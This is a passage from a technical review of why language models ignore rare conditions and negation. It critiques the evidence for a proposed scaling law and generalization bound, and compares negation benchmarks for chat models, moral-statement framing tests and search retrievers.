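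It is also unclear exactly what the group predicted. In their graphs, the rates for models of different sizes run from about 15% to 35% on the location task and from about 35% to 60% on the negation task. They held the imbalance ratio and the relative length at 5:1 in both tasks, so an equation with fixed constants would give one rate for each model size and could not predict 25% on one task and 50% on the other. The group must have adjusted at least the height of the line for each task. In that case, the test shows that errors grow at a similar pace across tasks, but anyone who wanted to predict the rate for a new task would first have to measure some error rates on that task.

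The rates also vary between the group's papers. On the time task at 100:1, Llama-2-7B had a rate of 70.5% in 2024, while the 2025 graph for the same task and model family ends below 70%. For random tokens, the 2024 rates at 100:1 were between 88% and 100%, but the 2025 graph ends at around 60%. Differences in prompt length may explain some of this, but the law's constants are still specific to a particular setup.

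#### From scratch or fine-tuned?

The 2024 synthetic results come from fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation that they lacked the computing power to assemble a large corpus and pretrain their own large model. For the 2025 law, they state explicitly in the main text that they trained every model from scratch on random tokens. But the appendix describes only "fine-tuning experiments" and repeats the 2024 settings and running times, including more than 100 hours to "fine-tune the synthetic dataset" with Llama-2-7B. The appendix may be left over from the earlier paper, but readers cannot be certain that the models had no earlier training.

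The amount of data is unclear too. The group reports 19.6 million tokens in the text but 1.96 million in a table. The number of synthetic samples also differs tenfold, from 11,800 in the preprint to 118,000 in the published version. The two smaller figures seem to belong together, as do the two larger ones, because each pair gives about 166 tokens per sample.

The larger pair fits the description of the dataset better. For each of six lengths and six imbalance ratios, the group made 100 sets, each with one rare sample and between 2 and 100 frequent ones, for a total of 118,800 samples. The smaller token count in the table is probably a mistake left in the published version.

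Even 19.6 million tokens is about 150,000 times less than Dolma. Training from scratch on so little data, all of it random, isolates the effect of frequency very well, but the conditions are very different from those under which OLMo learned about scientists and nurses.

### Does a larger model ignore more?

The claim about size is the law's most surprising part, since larger models are better at most tasks. Zhang and colleagues argue that larger models compress information more efficiently and absorb rare patterns into frequent ones. In the published version, they also cite earlier findings that larger models are more likely to give a famous quotation its usual ending when asked for a different one, and that they memorise frequent text faster than rare text.

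Their own evidence is weaker than these arguments. The 2024 experiments in ordinary English compared Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-J-6B, Phi-2 (2.8 billion parameters) and Pythia-410M, which differ in design and pretraining data as well as size. The largest tended to have the highest rates and the smallest the lowest, but the order in between was irregular. On the time and location tasks, Phi-2 had a higher rate than GPT-J, which is more than twice its size, in six of eight comparisons. Llama and Mistral are about the same size, but their rates on the time task at 100:1 differed by 11 points.

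The training settings also differed. The group updated the Pythia and Phi models after every 16 examples and the three larger models after every example. With the same number of passes through the data, the larger models received about 16 times as many updates. Both papers give the same settings, and the 2025 law for size uses models from all of these families, so it is hard to tell how much of the trend comes from size.

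The Pythia family avoids both problems. These are its rates on random tokens, in percent:

| Pythia model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
| 410M | 57.4 | 76.3 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| 1B | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
| 1.4B | 66.3 | 71.1 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| 2.8B | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 | 82.1 |

The average rises from 77.3% to 82.1% as model size increases more than seventeenfold, and nearly all of the rise comes with the largest model. That model ignores the distinguishing token much more often than the smallest at 10:1, but slightly less often at 50:1 and 100:1. If size has an effect here, it is small and depends on the imbalance.

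### Errors that disappear with more training

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), a separate group, repeated this kind of experiment in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*. They trained four Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, from scratch on random tokens. Each prompt had four shared tokens and one distinguishing token, followed by a one-token answer. After every pass through the data, they tested 500 frequent and 500 rare prompts and calculated the same ratio that Zhang and colleagues call R.

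In many of the settings tested, R climbed to nearly 100% early in training and eventually fell to 0%. The models first learned to give the frequent answer to everything that shared the four tokens and later learned the exceptions. Larger models reached the first stage sooner and got through it faster.

The apparent effect of model size therefore depends on when training stops. The large model will look worse early on, when only it has learned the frequent pattern, and better later, when only it has learned the exceptions. A rate measured at one point, such as after 40 passes, cannot separate a lasting effect of size from a difference in how fast models learn.

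The comparison is fairly direct, because Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate as Zhang and colleagues and, in many of their runs, the same 5:1 imbalance. Their prompts also have a relative length of 5. Zhang and colleagues write that they trained their models until further training brought no improvement, yet their error rates at these values were between about 20% and 40%. Either their models would have improved with more training, or some other difference between the setups caused the errors to persist.

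Huang and colleagues also measured what share of the model's total error came from rare examples. This share was small at first, because the model got nearly everything wrong and most examples were frequent. Since training reduces total error, the model learned the frequent pattern first. Most of the remaining error then came from the rare examples, and further training reduced it. On this account, a frequent pattern overshadows a rare one when training stops before the model has learned the rare one.

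They kept the total amount of data fixed, so raising the ratio of frequent to rare examples from 5:1 to 100:1 left fewer rare examples to memorise, and the models recovered faster. With 2.6 million tokens and six tokens per example, there are about 72,000 rare examples at 5:1 and only about 4,300 at 100:1. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the number of rare examples the same and added frequent ones. The two findings can therefore both be right, even though the faster recovery seems to contradict the law. Together they show that the number of errors a model makes depends on how many exceptions it has to learn as well as on the ratio.

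Recovery took longer with more data and with ordinary language. Huang and colleagues had another language model write invented statements, such as ones about a "Starfire Crystal Engine" whose output is "Pure Nova" in five conditions and "Quantum Flux" in a sixth. They then fine-tuned pretrained Pythia models on these statements. The initial rise was brief or absent because these models could already pick up patterns quickly, but the decline was slower than with the same number of random tokens.

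Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why the errors persist in commercial-scale models. In their account, a corpus of trillions of tokens contains very many rare facts, and training ends before the model has learned to treat each one as an exception. This fits their experiments and would explain why the errors are temporary in small models but lasting in OLMo. But neither group has tested the explanation at that scale. The most direct test would be to add text about women in AI to Dolma, retrain OLMo and repeat the request.

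## Theoretical explanations of why frequent patterns win

The training experiments show that imbalance makes a model ignore conditions more often, but not why. Most explanations start from the fact that training reduces a model's average error, to which rare examples contribute little.

### What the training loss rewards

The loss on a training example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1 and 0.69 nats for a probability of 1/2.

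Take the two patterns from before, "A and B give C" (frequent) and "A and D give E" (rare), and a model that ignores the distinguishing word. The best it can do is to give each answer a probability equal to its frequency. At an imbalance ratio of 10:1, that means 10/11 for C and 1/11 for E. The model loses 0.095 nats on each frequent example and 2.40 on each rare one, so its average loss is

(10/11) × 0.095 + (1/11) × 2.40 ≈ 0.305

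At 100:1, the loss on each rare example rises to 4.62 nats, but the average loss falls to 0.056. A model that used the distinguishing word could reduce the loss to zero at either ratio. Learning to use the word therefore lowers the average loss by at most 0.305 nats per example at 10:1 and 0.056 at 100:1, which is 82% less.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about gradients, which determine how training adjusts a model's parameters. It shows that, for a simplified model, the gradient linked to a combination of words is limited by the product of how often the combination occurs and how far the model's predictions after that combination are from the truth. For the rare pattern above, this product is 1/11 × 10/11 = 0.083 at 10:1 and 0.0098 at 100:1, so the limit is about eight times lower at 100:1.

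Both calculations are averages per example, but in the experiments described earlier, Zhang and colleagues kept the number of rare statements fixed and added frequent ones. The total saving from learning the word therefore grows with the ratio, from about 3.4 nats per rare statement at 10:1 (11 examples at 0.305) to 5.6 at 100:1. The models also saw each rare statement 40 times at every ratio, so the average loss alone doesn't explain why their error rates rose. The additional frequent examples may undo part of what the model learns from each rare one.

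A bigger gap in the explanation is that training should favor even a small reduction in loss. A large model has enough parameters to fit both patterns exactly, which would give it a lower loss than ignoring the word. Something must therefore stop training before the model fits both, or make the model apply the frequent pattern despite the exceptions it has seen. Huang and colleagues argue that training ends too early, while Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to the model's ability to generalize.

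### The generalization bound

A model generalizes if it does well on examples that were not in its training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that overshadowing is over-generalization, in which the model extends the frequent pattern to prompts where it doesn't apply. To support this, they derive an upper limit on the model's error on new examples of the frequent pattern:

error on new examples ≲ training error + 2μ × complexity + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

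The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The terms on the right are as follows:

- The training error is the average loss on the m frequent examples in the training data.
- The complexity term is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well models of the given kind could fit random labels. If they can fit noise, a low training error is weaker evidence that the model has found a real pattern.
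- The factor μ is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the loss can change when the model's scores change slightly. It depends on L, the length of the prompt relative to the distinguishing part.
- The last term allows for an unrepresentative sample. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, so for 95% confidence this term is 0.39 with 10 frequent examples and 0.12 with 100.

The formula for μ is

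μ = √(1 + (Σ 1/h(L))²) × (1 − p)

The sum has one term for each wrong answer, p is the softmax term for the right answer (roughly its probability), and h(L) grows with L. A longer shared prompt therefore makes μ smaller.

The bound falls as the number of frequent examples or the relative length grows. Hallucination rates rise with the same two factors, which Zhang and colleagues take as support for their explanation.

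In 2024, Zhang and colleagues also measured generalization indirectly with the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which is high when different training examples push the model's parameters in the same direction. They report that it "correlates well" with the hallucination rate across imbalance ratios and prompt lengths, but they show this only in graphs, without a correlation coefficient. The correlation is also unsurprising, because at an imbalance ratio of 100:1 nearly all the examples in a set share a prompt and an answer, so their gradients will tend to agree whether or not generalization causes the errors.

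Their test with weight decay is more informative, because it changes the training method but not the data. Weight decay penalises large parameter values and often helps models generalise. Increasing it led to more hallucinations, as the theory predicts. But weight decay may also make it harder to memorise individual exceptions, and in these datasets a model could only get the rare answers right by memorising them. A failure to memorise would therefore explain the result equally well.

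### What the bound leaves out

The bound limits errors on the frequent pattern and contains no term for errors on the rare one. Two models could both answer every frequent query correctly, while on rare queries one is always correct and the other always gives the frequent answer. Their relative hallucination rates would be 0% and 100%, yet both would satisfy the bound. To conclude that models do worse on the rare pattern, we must also assume that a model which learns the frequent pattern better will apply it more widely. That assumption is the over-generalization hypothesis itself, so the bound isn't evidence for it.

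The bound also has a different shape from the log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in imbalance has the same effect. The last term of the bound falls by 0.27 when m goes from 10 to 100, but by only 0.08 when it goes from 100 to 1,000. At best, the bound predicts the direction of the effect.

To show that μ shrinks with length, Zhang and colleagues assume that training has reached a late stage, where the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. The false answer never follows the prompt in the data, so they take its probability to be close to zero. But a model in that state would hardly ever produce the hallucinations that the derivation is supposed to explain.

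Zhang and colleagues treat everything in the derivation except L and m as constant, including model size. If model size did vary, the derivation would probably conflict with their law, in which larger models hallucinate more. Larger models can usually fit random labels better, which raises the complexity term and loosens the bound. By the reasoning they apply to length and frequency, a looser bound should mean fewer hallucinations.

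### Rarity or competition?

A simpler explanation, the long-tail account, is that models do badly on anything that rarely appears in their training data. It is named after the many facts that each appear only a few times in a corpus. Zhang and colleagues reject this account as incomplete, arguing that pieces of knowledge compete inside the model, so a more dominant fact can override even one that is not rare.

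Their experiments only partly support this. Each set had one rare statement at every ratio, yet the error rate rose with the ratio, so the number of rare examples can't be all that matters. But the rare statement's share of the data fell from a third at 2:1 to about 1% at 100:1, so rarity in that sense could still explain the increase. They also never tested the claim about facts that are not rare, since the overshadowed pattern always had a single example per set.

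Sun and colleagues describe how overshadowing would differ from a long-tail error. They measure the association between an answer and a combination of words in the prompt, which need not be adjacent, as the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer becomes when those words are present. In overshadowing, the wrong answer has a much stronger association than the right one. In a long-tail error, both associations are close to zero and the model is more or less guessing.

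One example is a prompt to OLMo about a successful singer born in New York whose name starts with "El". The model continued with Elton John, who was born in England. Adding "he never watched the Lion King" made that answer more likely despite the word "never", presumably because the model associates the film's title with Elton John, who wrote songs for it.

To test the idea more widely, Sun and colleagues searched for the words in a prompt that were most responsible for a false answer. They kept those words, which made up half of the prompt, and replaced the rest in various ways. The same false answer recurred in 42.5% of cases for OLMo-7B and 46.5% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Words picked by the best competing method reproduced it in 27.5% and 19.8% of cases, respectively. Part of a prompt can therefore be enough to trigger a specific false answer, which is hard to explain if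 the model is only guessing.

The most direct comparison of rarity and competition comes from older systems that match names in a text to Wikipedia entries. Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes*, collected names that several people or things share, such as "Michael Jordan", who may be the basketball player or a scientist. They also collected rare entries whose names are mostly unambiguous. They scored eight systems with the F-score, where 1 is perfect. These are the results for two of the newest systems at the time:

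| System | Rare, mostly unambiguous name | Shared name, common meaning | Shared name, less common meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENRE | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| REL | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.21 |

The systems handled rare entries easily when nothing else had the same name, so rarity alone did not cause the errors. Human annotators scored 0.96 on a small sample of the less common meanings, which shows that the texts usually contained enough information. On the less common meanings, 44% of GENRE's answers and 51% of REL's were wrong and matched the system's choice when the context gave no clue. However, the systems scored far lower even on the common meanings than on unambiguous names. Much of the gap between the less common meanings and unambiguous names therefore comes from ambiguity itself, and the rest from competition with a more frequent meaning.

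A much newer result is also weak evidence against rarity as an explanation. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports a correlation of only −0.04 between a medical concept's frequency and how often models invent a code for it. But the paper measures frequency in the test dataset, and a concept that is rare there may be common in the models' training data.

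### Evidence from deleting frequent examples

If frequent examples do harm by competing with rare ones, deleting some of the frequent examples should help even when the number of rare ones stays the same. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this on image classifiers in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. The classifiers predicted whether celebrities in photos had blond hair. Few of the blond celebrities were men, so gender was a useful but unreliable clue.

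The researchers first gave the rarer combinations of gender and hair colour extra weight, so that every combination counted equally in the loss. The largest networks then classified all the training photos correctly but got more than 60% of new photos wrong in the worst-performing combination. The networks had apparently relied on gender and memorised the exceptions. When the researchers instead deleted photos until all the combinations were equally common, which left 3.4% of the data, the error in the worst-performing combination was 15.1%.

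This is strong evidence for competition, at least in images, because the smallest group had the same number of photos and the same weight in the loss in both cases. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that, among all the ways to fit the training data perfectly, a large network favours the one that requires the least memorising. Their explanation also covers what the loss calculation leaves unexplained. When exceptions are rare, the network memorises less by following the shortcut and memorising the exceptions than by learning a less clear-cut rule that works for everyone. A model that does this can fit every exception in its training data and still fail on new ones.

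Their results also suggest that the effect of model size depends on the training method. Larger networks did worse on the smallest groups when trained with the extra weights, but better when trained on balanced data. Without either correction, which is closer to how developers normally train language models, small and large networks both did badly.

### Limited capacity

A model can easily fit two patterns in an experiment, but it can't store everything in a corpus of trillions of tokens. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) study what this limit implies for a large set of plausible claims of which a few, chosen at random, are true. No rule can separate the true claims from the false ones, so the model has to store which are true. If it recognises every true claim but stores only b nats of information per true claim, it must also accept at least a share e^(−b)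 of the false ones. This minimum is 37% at 1 nat and 0.7% at 5 nats.

General rules take up the same limited model capacity as individual facts. In experiments with small models trained from scratch on symbolic facts, adding rules led the models to accept more false claims, even though the number of facts stayed the same. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) argues that models learn widespread structure first and store rare facts in whatever capacity is left. On this account, a model could easily learn which names usually go with "AI scientist" and have little room for the less common ones.

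Under this theory, more capacity should mean fewer errors, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues on model size. Xu and colleagues did find in their experiments that larger models handled the trade-off better. They also point out that good performance on new examples doesn't guarantee that a model can tell facts from falsehoods, which is another reason not to infer hallucination rates from a generalization bound.

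Limited capacity is an unlikely cause of the errors in the controlled experiments. Pythia-2.8B has about 237,000 parameters per sample in Zhang and colleagues' synthetic dataset if the preprint's count of 11,800 samples is right. If the dataset is ten times larger, the model still has about 24,000 per sample. Huang and colleagues' models also learned the exceptions in many settings after enough training.

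### Are there too few negated statements?

For negation, researchers often give a more specific version of the rarity account. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) suggests that negated text may be underrepresented in training data because people mostly say what is the case rather than what isn't. This could mean that models see too little negation to learn what "not" does, but that doesn't fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that "not" nearly always shifts a model's preference in the right direction. It could also mean that particular facts rarely appear in negated form, which is again a case of competition. The training data would then contain "Madrid is the capital of Spain" many times, but hardly ever a sentence about which city is not the capital.

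None of these accounts covers a further difficulty, which is that a negated question such as "Which city is not the capital of Spain?" has thousands of right answers instead of one. Suppose that "not" cuts the probability of "Madrid" from 90% to 10%, and that the model divides the other 90% equally among 20 cities. Each of them gets 4.5%, so a model that always picks the most probable answer still outputs "Madrid". Training on more negated text would not necessarily help, because that text would name many different cities. The same could happen with a request for female AI scientists, which also has many right answers.

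### Experiments that would separate the accounts

Rarity and competition make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the training data:

| Change | Prediction if rarity is the cause | Prediction if competition is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Delete frequent statements and keep the rare ones | No change if their number matters, fewer errors if their share matters | Fewer errors |
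| Replace the frequent statements with equally many unrelated ones | No change | Fewer errors |
| Add many more statements of both patterns to a large corpus, at the same ratio | Fewer errors | Little change |

The replacement experiment is the cleanest because it removes the competing pattern without changing the number of rare statements or their share of the data. The last experiment would test the claim that a competing pattern can override even a common fact. To rule out that training ended too early, researchers would have to continue each run until the errors stopped falling. Repeating the runs with several sizes of one model family would also test the capacity account, which predicts fewer errors in larger models.

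## Tests of negated questions and searches

Tests of finished models show how often the error occurs in systems that people use, although controlled training is better for finding its causes. Most of these tests add "not" to a question or statement and check whether the answer changes. Larger models usually do better, but recent commercial models still often answer as if the "not" were absent. Many search systems have the same problem.

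### Early tests

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2020) tested BERT and similar models, which fill gaps in a text, on pairs of sentences such as "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". The models hardly distinguished between the two. In an earlier version of the paper, they also negated 305 questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and a BERT model largely ignored the change.

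Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, repeated the second test on a larger scale. They trained five copies of BERT, each on a different collection of questions about passages. Each model answers by copying words from the passage or by marking the question as unanswerable. They negated every test question, so that "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who wasn't the Norse leader", but scored the models against the original answers, so a low score is good. For comparison, they added a filler word such as "really" to the original questions, which should not change the answers.

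| Training data | Plain questions | With a filler word | Negated questions | Negated as a share of plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 69.5 | 2.0 | 3% |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 31.2 | 16.1 | 48% |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 56.5 | 42.0 | 72% |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 87% |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 67.6 | 68.9 | 94% |

The first three columns of numbers are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words, so the last column only approximates how often a model kept its answer. The model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, failed most clearly. Its score fell 5.9 points when the researchers added a filler word but only 4.6 points when they added a negation.

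The SQuAD model seems to have done almost perfectly, but probably for the wrong reason. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that crowd workers wrote to be unanswerable, often by negating something. In its training set, 85% of the questions with "n't" and 89% of those with "never" had no answer, compared with 6% to 48% in the other collections. A model could therefore learn to decline any question that contains "n't". That keeps it from repeating the original answer, but it would also decline negated questions that the passage does answer. In the terms used here, the negation has become the dominant condition and the rest of the question the ignored one.

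Truong and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models did worse at completing negated statements. They tested pretrained models on statements including one about what ibuprofen isn't, and measured the share of the top guesses' probability that fell on a list of wrong words such as "painkiller" and "medicine". Among GPT-Neo models with 125 million to about 6 billion parameters, the smallest did best. But the score doesn't account for whether a model can complete the plain statement, so a small model may do well because it has never learned what ibuprofen is. The wrong words' share was also low, below 15% at every size.

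When the test put the plain statement first ("An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of"), the share of wrong words rose sharply. It rose further when the researchers replaced "expectorant" with a placeholder. Since the models could no longer be drawing on a stored fact about the drug, they were probably copying the word from the first sentence.

### Eight recent models

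Yoon and colleagues avoided the problem of ignorance by counting only questions that a model first answered correctly. Their 105,048 pairs of plain and negated questions come from six existing benchmarks:

- PopQA and RippleEdits ask for facts from memory. RippleEdits uses unfinished sentences, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not".
- PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds ask about invented people, using documents supplied with the question.
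- GQA and PTR ask about pictures, for example what isn't the colour of a shirt.

Each plain question has up to four negated versions, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". The results below cover 52,743 pairs, the half of the data reserved for testing. The first column is the answer change rate, and the second is the remaining share of correct answers, which the models repeated.

| Model | Changed | Repeated | Lowest and highest change rate on any benchmark | Accuracy on plain questions |
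|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.1% | 60.9% | 14.1% to 66.4% | 32.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.4% | 52.6% | 31.1% to 58.3% | 41.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6% | 37.4% | 42.9% to 77.5% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52.9% | 47.1% | 24.5% to 66.2% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 71.1% | 13.5% to 43.3% | 39.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46.0% | 54.0% | 30.5% to 65.3% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 52.0% | 31.6% to 61.4% | 52.3% |
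| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 39.7% | 34.9% to 73.7% | 54.3% |

The two commercial models answered more plain questions correctly than the others but were not the best at negation. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, changed its answer slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 5 and much more often than GPT-5.6 Luna. Llama and OLMo can't process pictures, so their averages cover only the four text benchmarks. Luna's average on those four is 42.4%, below OLMo's.

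Models can ignore "not" even when the question isn't about a fact they saw often in pretraining, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain". On SynthWorlds, which uses invented people, the models repeated 57% to 76% of their correct answers when the question was negated. Training frequency may still matter more generally. People ask far more plain questions than negated ones, so a model may have learned to give whatever answer the documents link to the names in the question.

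The form of the negation may also affect accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy when prompts express the same negation with a prefix rather than with "not". All four forms in the table's data are separate words or contractions, so the rates may not apply to prefixed words like "unlikely".

### Larger models repeat themselves less

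Results for the three Gemma models contradict the claim that larger models do worse. Their answer change rate rises with size, from 39.1% to 47.4% to 62.6%. It also rises with size on five of the six benchmarks individually, all except PhantomWiki, where the middle model does worst.

Each model has its own set of correctly answered questions, which could distort the comparison, but the 27B model's accuracy on plain questions is only about three points higher than the 12B model's. If the 27B model correctly answered every question the 12B model did, plus a few more, and changed its answer on all the extra ones, the answer change rate would rise only from 47% to about 51%. Most of the improvement must therefore come from questions that both models could answer.

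Kim and colleagues found the same trend in three other families. Dividing their BLD scores by accuracy on the plain questions gives the share of correct answers that a model repeated. When answering freely, Qwen2.5 repeated 57% at 3 billion parameters and 42% at 72 billion. Llama 3.2 repeated 71% at 1 billion and 46% at 11 billion. In the Llama 3.1 family, larger models had lower BLD scores on all four tasks.

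These are chat models tested on questions they can answer, whereas the GPT-Neo models were only pretrained and were tested on statements they may not have understood. The earlier finding may still be right for models like GPT-Neo. For current chat models, the evidence favours larger ones, though size doesn't solve the problem, since even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model repeated two in five of its correct answers.

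### Confidence and favourite answers

The link between confidence and repetition described earlier is an average over the six open models, and its strength and shape vary by model. Yoon and colleagues measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The link fits the idea of competition from the last section, because a stronger association between the question and the original answer is harder to overcome.

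Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted questions by how many views the answer's Wikipedia page gets. Their four models did about equally well in the lower half of the range, but their BLD scores were higher for the most popular answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between the least and most popular quarters was 31 points. Some of the increase may reflect better knowledge of famous answers, because the BLD score can rise with accuracy on plain questions.

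Besides the effect of confidence, models tend to repeat the same few answers under negation, which Yoon and colleagues call preference negation bias. For example, a model that usually says "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of a country would be right for Spain but wrong for France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, the answer change rate was lower when the original answer was also the model's preferred answer under negation. For Gemma 3 12B, the rate was 34.2% in those cases and 53.2% otherwise.

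Part of this gap comes from how it was measured. The researchers picked each favourite from the same test answers, and repeated answers counted towards the tally. If a model answers "blue" to hundreds of plain questions about colour and often repeats it when the questions are negated, those repeats make "blue" the favourite. Picking the favourites from a separate set of questions would show how much of the gap remains.

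### The same question in four formats

Kim and colleagues tested four older models on each of their four tasks. The table gives the share of correct answers that each model repeated under negation, again calculated from the BLD scores.

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 41% | 46% | 35% | 55% |
| Choosing from four options | 38% | 71% | 70% | 35% |
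| Filling a gap | 57% | 57% | 51% | 60% |
| Free reply | 48% | 39% | 32% | 31% |

The results depend on the question format as much as on the model. Mistral repeated 32% of its correct answers when replying freely but 70% when choosing from a list. Claude 3.5 Haiku did best on two tasks and worst on the other two. A single rate for "ignoring negation" is therefore of little use unless the format is also reported. Judging from the percentages, each task appears to have had about 356 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

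Models that reason before answering did better. OpenAI's o1 repeated 38% of its correct free replies, compared with 48% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but o1 is a much stronger model in other ways. Two versions of Qwen2.5-7B allow a fairer comparison. The ordinary version repeated 53% of its correct answers, while the one Kim and colleagues had trained further on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning repeated 20%.

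One of its answers shows how the reasoning can help. The question was which player was not sent off in the 2000 Charity Shield, a football match. The ordinary version named Roy Keane, who was sent off. The reasoning version also arrived at Keane first, but then took account of the "not" in the question and named an opponent, Jimmy Floyd Hasselbaink.

### "Should" and "should not"

Negation can also reverse a judgment instead of ruling out a name. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed with statements about 14 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. The prompt included either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". A consistent model that always takes a side will agree with only one of these statements, so its rates of agreement with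 the two should add up to 100%.

| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

On average, adding "not" to a statement made almost no difference to how often the small models agreed with it. Elkins and Chun count disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the action, and by that measure the small models endorsed it 77% of the time when the statement contained "not". But those models mostly rejected both the "should" and "should not" versions, so the 77% doesn't mean that they recommended robbery.

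The average also combines very different results from different dilemmas. The small models agreed with "He should rob the store" 52% of the time and never with "He should not rob the store". In a dilemma about a soldier ordered to fire on a building, they always agreed that the soldier should fire and always disagreed that he should not. Those answers are perfectly consistent by Elkins and Chun's scoring, although Elkins and Chun write that the models ignored the negation there.

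Another explanation is that a model may answer "disagree" to reject the robbery rather than the statement about it. Two trained annotators coded 198 responses, including 102 that the automatic scoring had counted as endorsements. Of those 102, 39 weren't endorsements, and in 25 of the 39 the model had opposed the action. The models had to give their decision before their reasons, which makes this mistake more likely. A model that makes it has in effect dropped the "not" when choosing its label, even if its explanation is sensible.

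The study's main score, the Negation Sensitivity Index, is the gap between a model's highest and lowest endorsement rates across four wordings. It ranges from 0, when the model's judgment stays the same, to 1, when the judgment reverses completely. Phi-4-mini, a small open model, scored 0.86 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.18. Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it.

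Two of the four wordings change more than the negation, though. One is that the repairman should save his daughter "even if it means he must rob the store", and the other is that he should not save her "if it means he must rob the store". The index therefore mixes negation with other effects. On the simple pair alone, the agreement rates of Grok 4.1 with reasoning added up to within about one percentage point of 100%, so it handled plain negation almost perfectly on average.

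None of this shows whether a model will obey an instruction that contains "not", because the models only judged statements. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies such instructions and finds that they partly suppress the forbidden output even when the model fails to comply. This resembles the shifts in preference that Zhou and colleagues measured.

### Search

Search systems also have trouble with negation, though often with negation in the documents rather than in the query. *NevIR* (2023) introduced a benchmark of document pairs that differ only by a negation, such as one saying that a box is locked and another that it is unlocked. For each document, crowd workers wrote a query that fits it better than the other document in the pair. Systems are scored on pairwise ranking accuracy, where random guessing gets 25%.

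Two years later, *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests and added newer systems. People score 100% on the benchmark.

| Type of system | How it compares a query with a document | Range of scores | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Matches weighted words | 2.0% to 9.9% | SPLADE-v3 |
| Late interaction | Encodes the two separately, with one vector per token | 12.8% to 19.8% | ColBERTv1 |
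| Bi-encoder | Encodes the two separately, with one vector each | 6.5% to 39.0% | GritLM-7B |
| Cross-encoder | Reads the two together | 24.9% to 65.2% | Jina reranker v2 |
| Listwise language model | Reads the query with several documents and puts them in order | 11.4% to 77.3% | o3-mini |

Most systems of the first three types did worse than guessing, which suggests that they ignored the negation.

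The design of a bi-encoder makes this likely. It turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and scores a document by the dot product of its vector with the query's. Call the two queries q₁ and q₂ and the matching documents d₁ and d₂. To get the pair right, the system needs

q₁ · (d₁ − d₂) > 0 and q₂ · (d₁ − d₂) < 0

The two query vectors must therefore point in opposite directions along the difference between the document vectors. But that difference is small because the documents share nearly all their words, and the query vectors are similar because the queries are on the same topic. Unless the encoder gives negation a lot of weight, the products of both query vectors with the difference will have the same sign. The encoder also compresses each document before any query is available, so it can't use the query to determine that one "not" matters more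 than the rest of the text.

A cross-encoder doesn't have this limitation, because every word of the query can affect how it processes the document. But it is slower, because it has to process every document again for each query, whereas a search engine can compute document vectors once and store them. Developers therefore mostly use cross-encoders and listwise models to reorder a short list that a faster system has found.

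Design doesn't fully explain the scores, however. GritLM, a bi-encoder, scored higher than several cross-encoders, including RankLlama (31.6%), which has about as many parameters as GritLM. The best cross-encoder has only 278 million parameters. Van den Elsen and colleagues suspect that it was trained on more or better examples of negation, but its developers have not published the training data.

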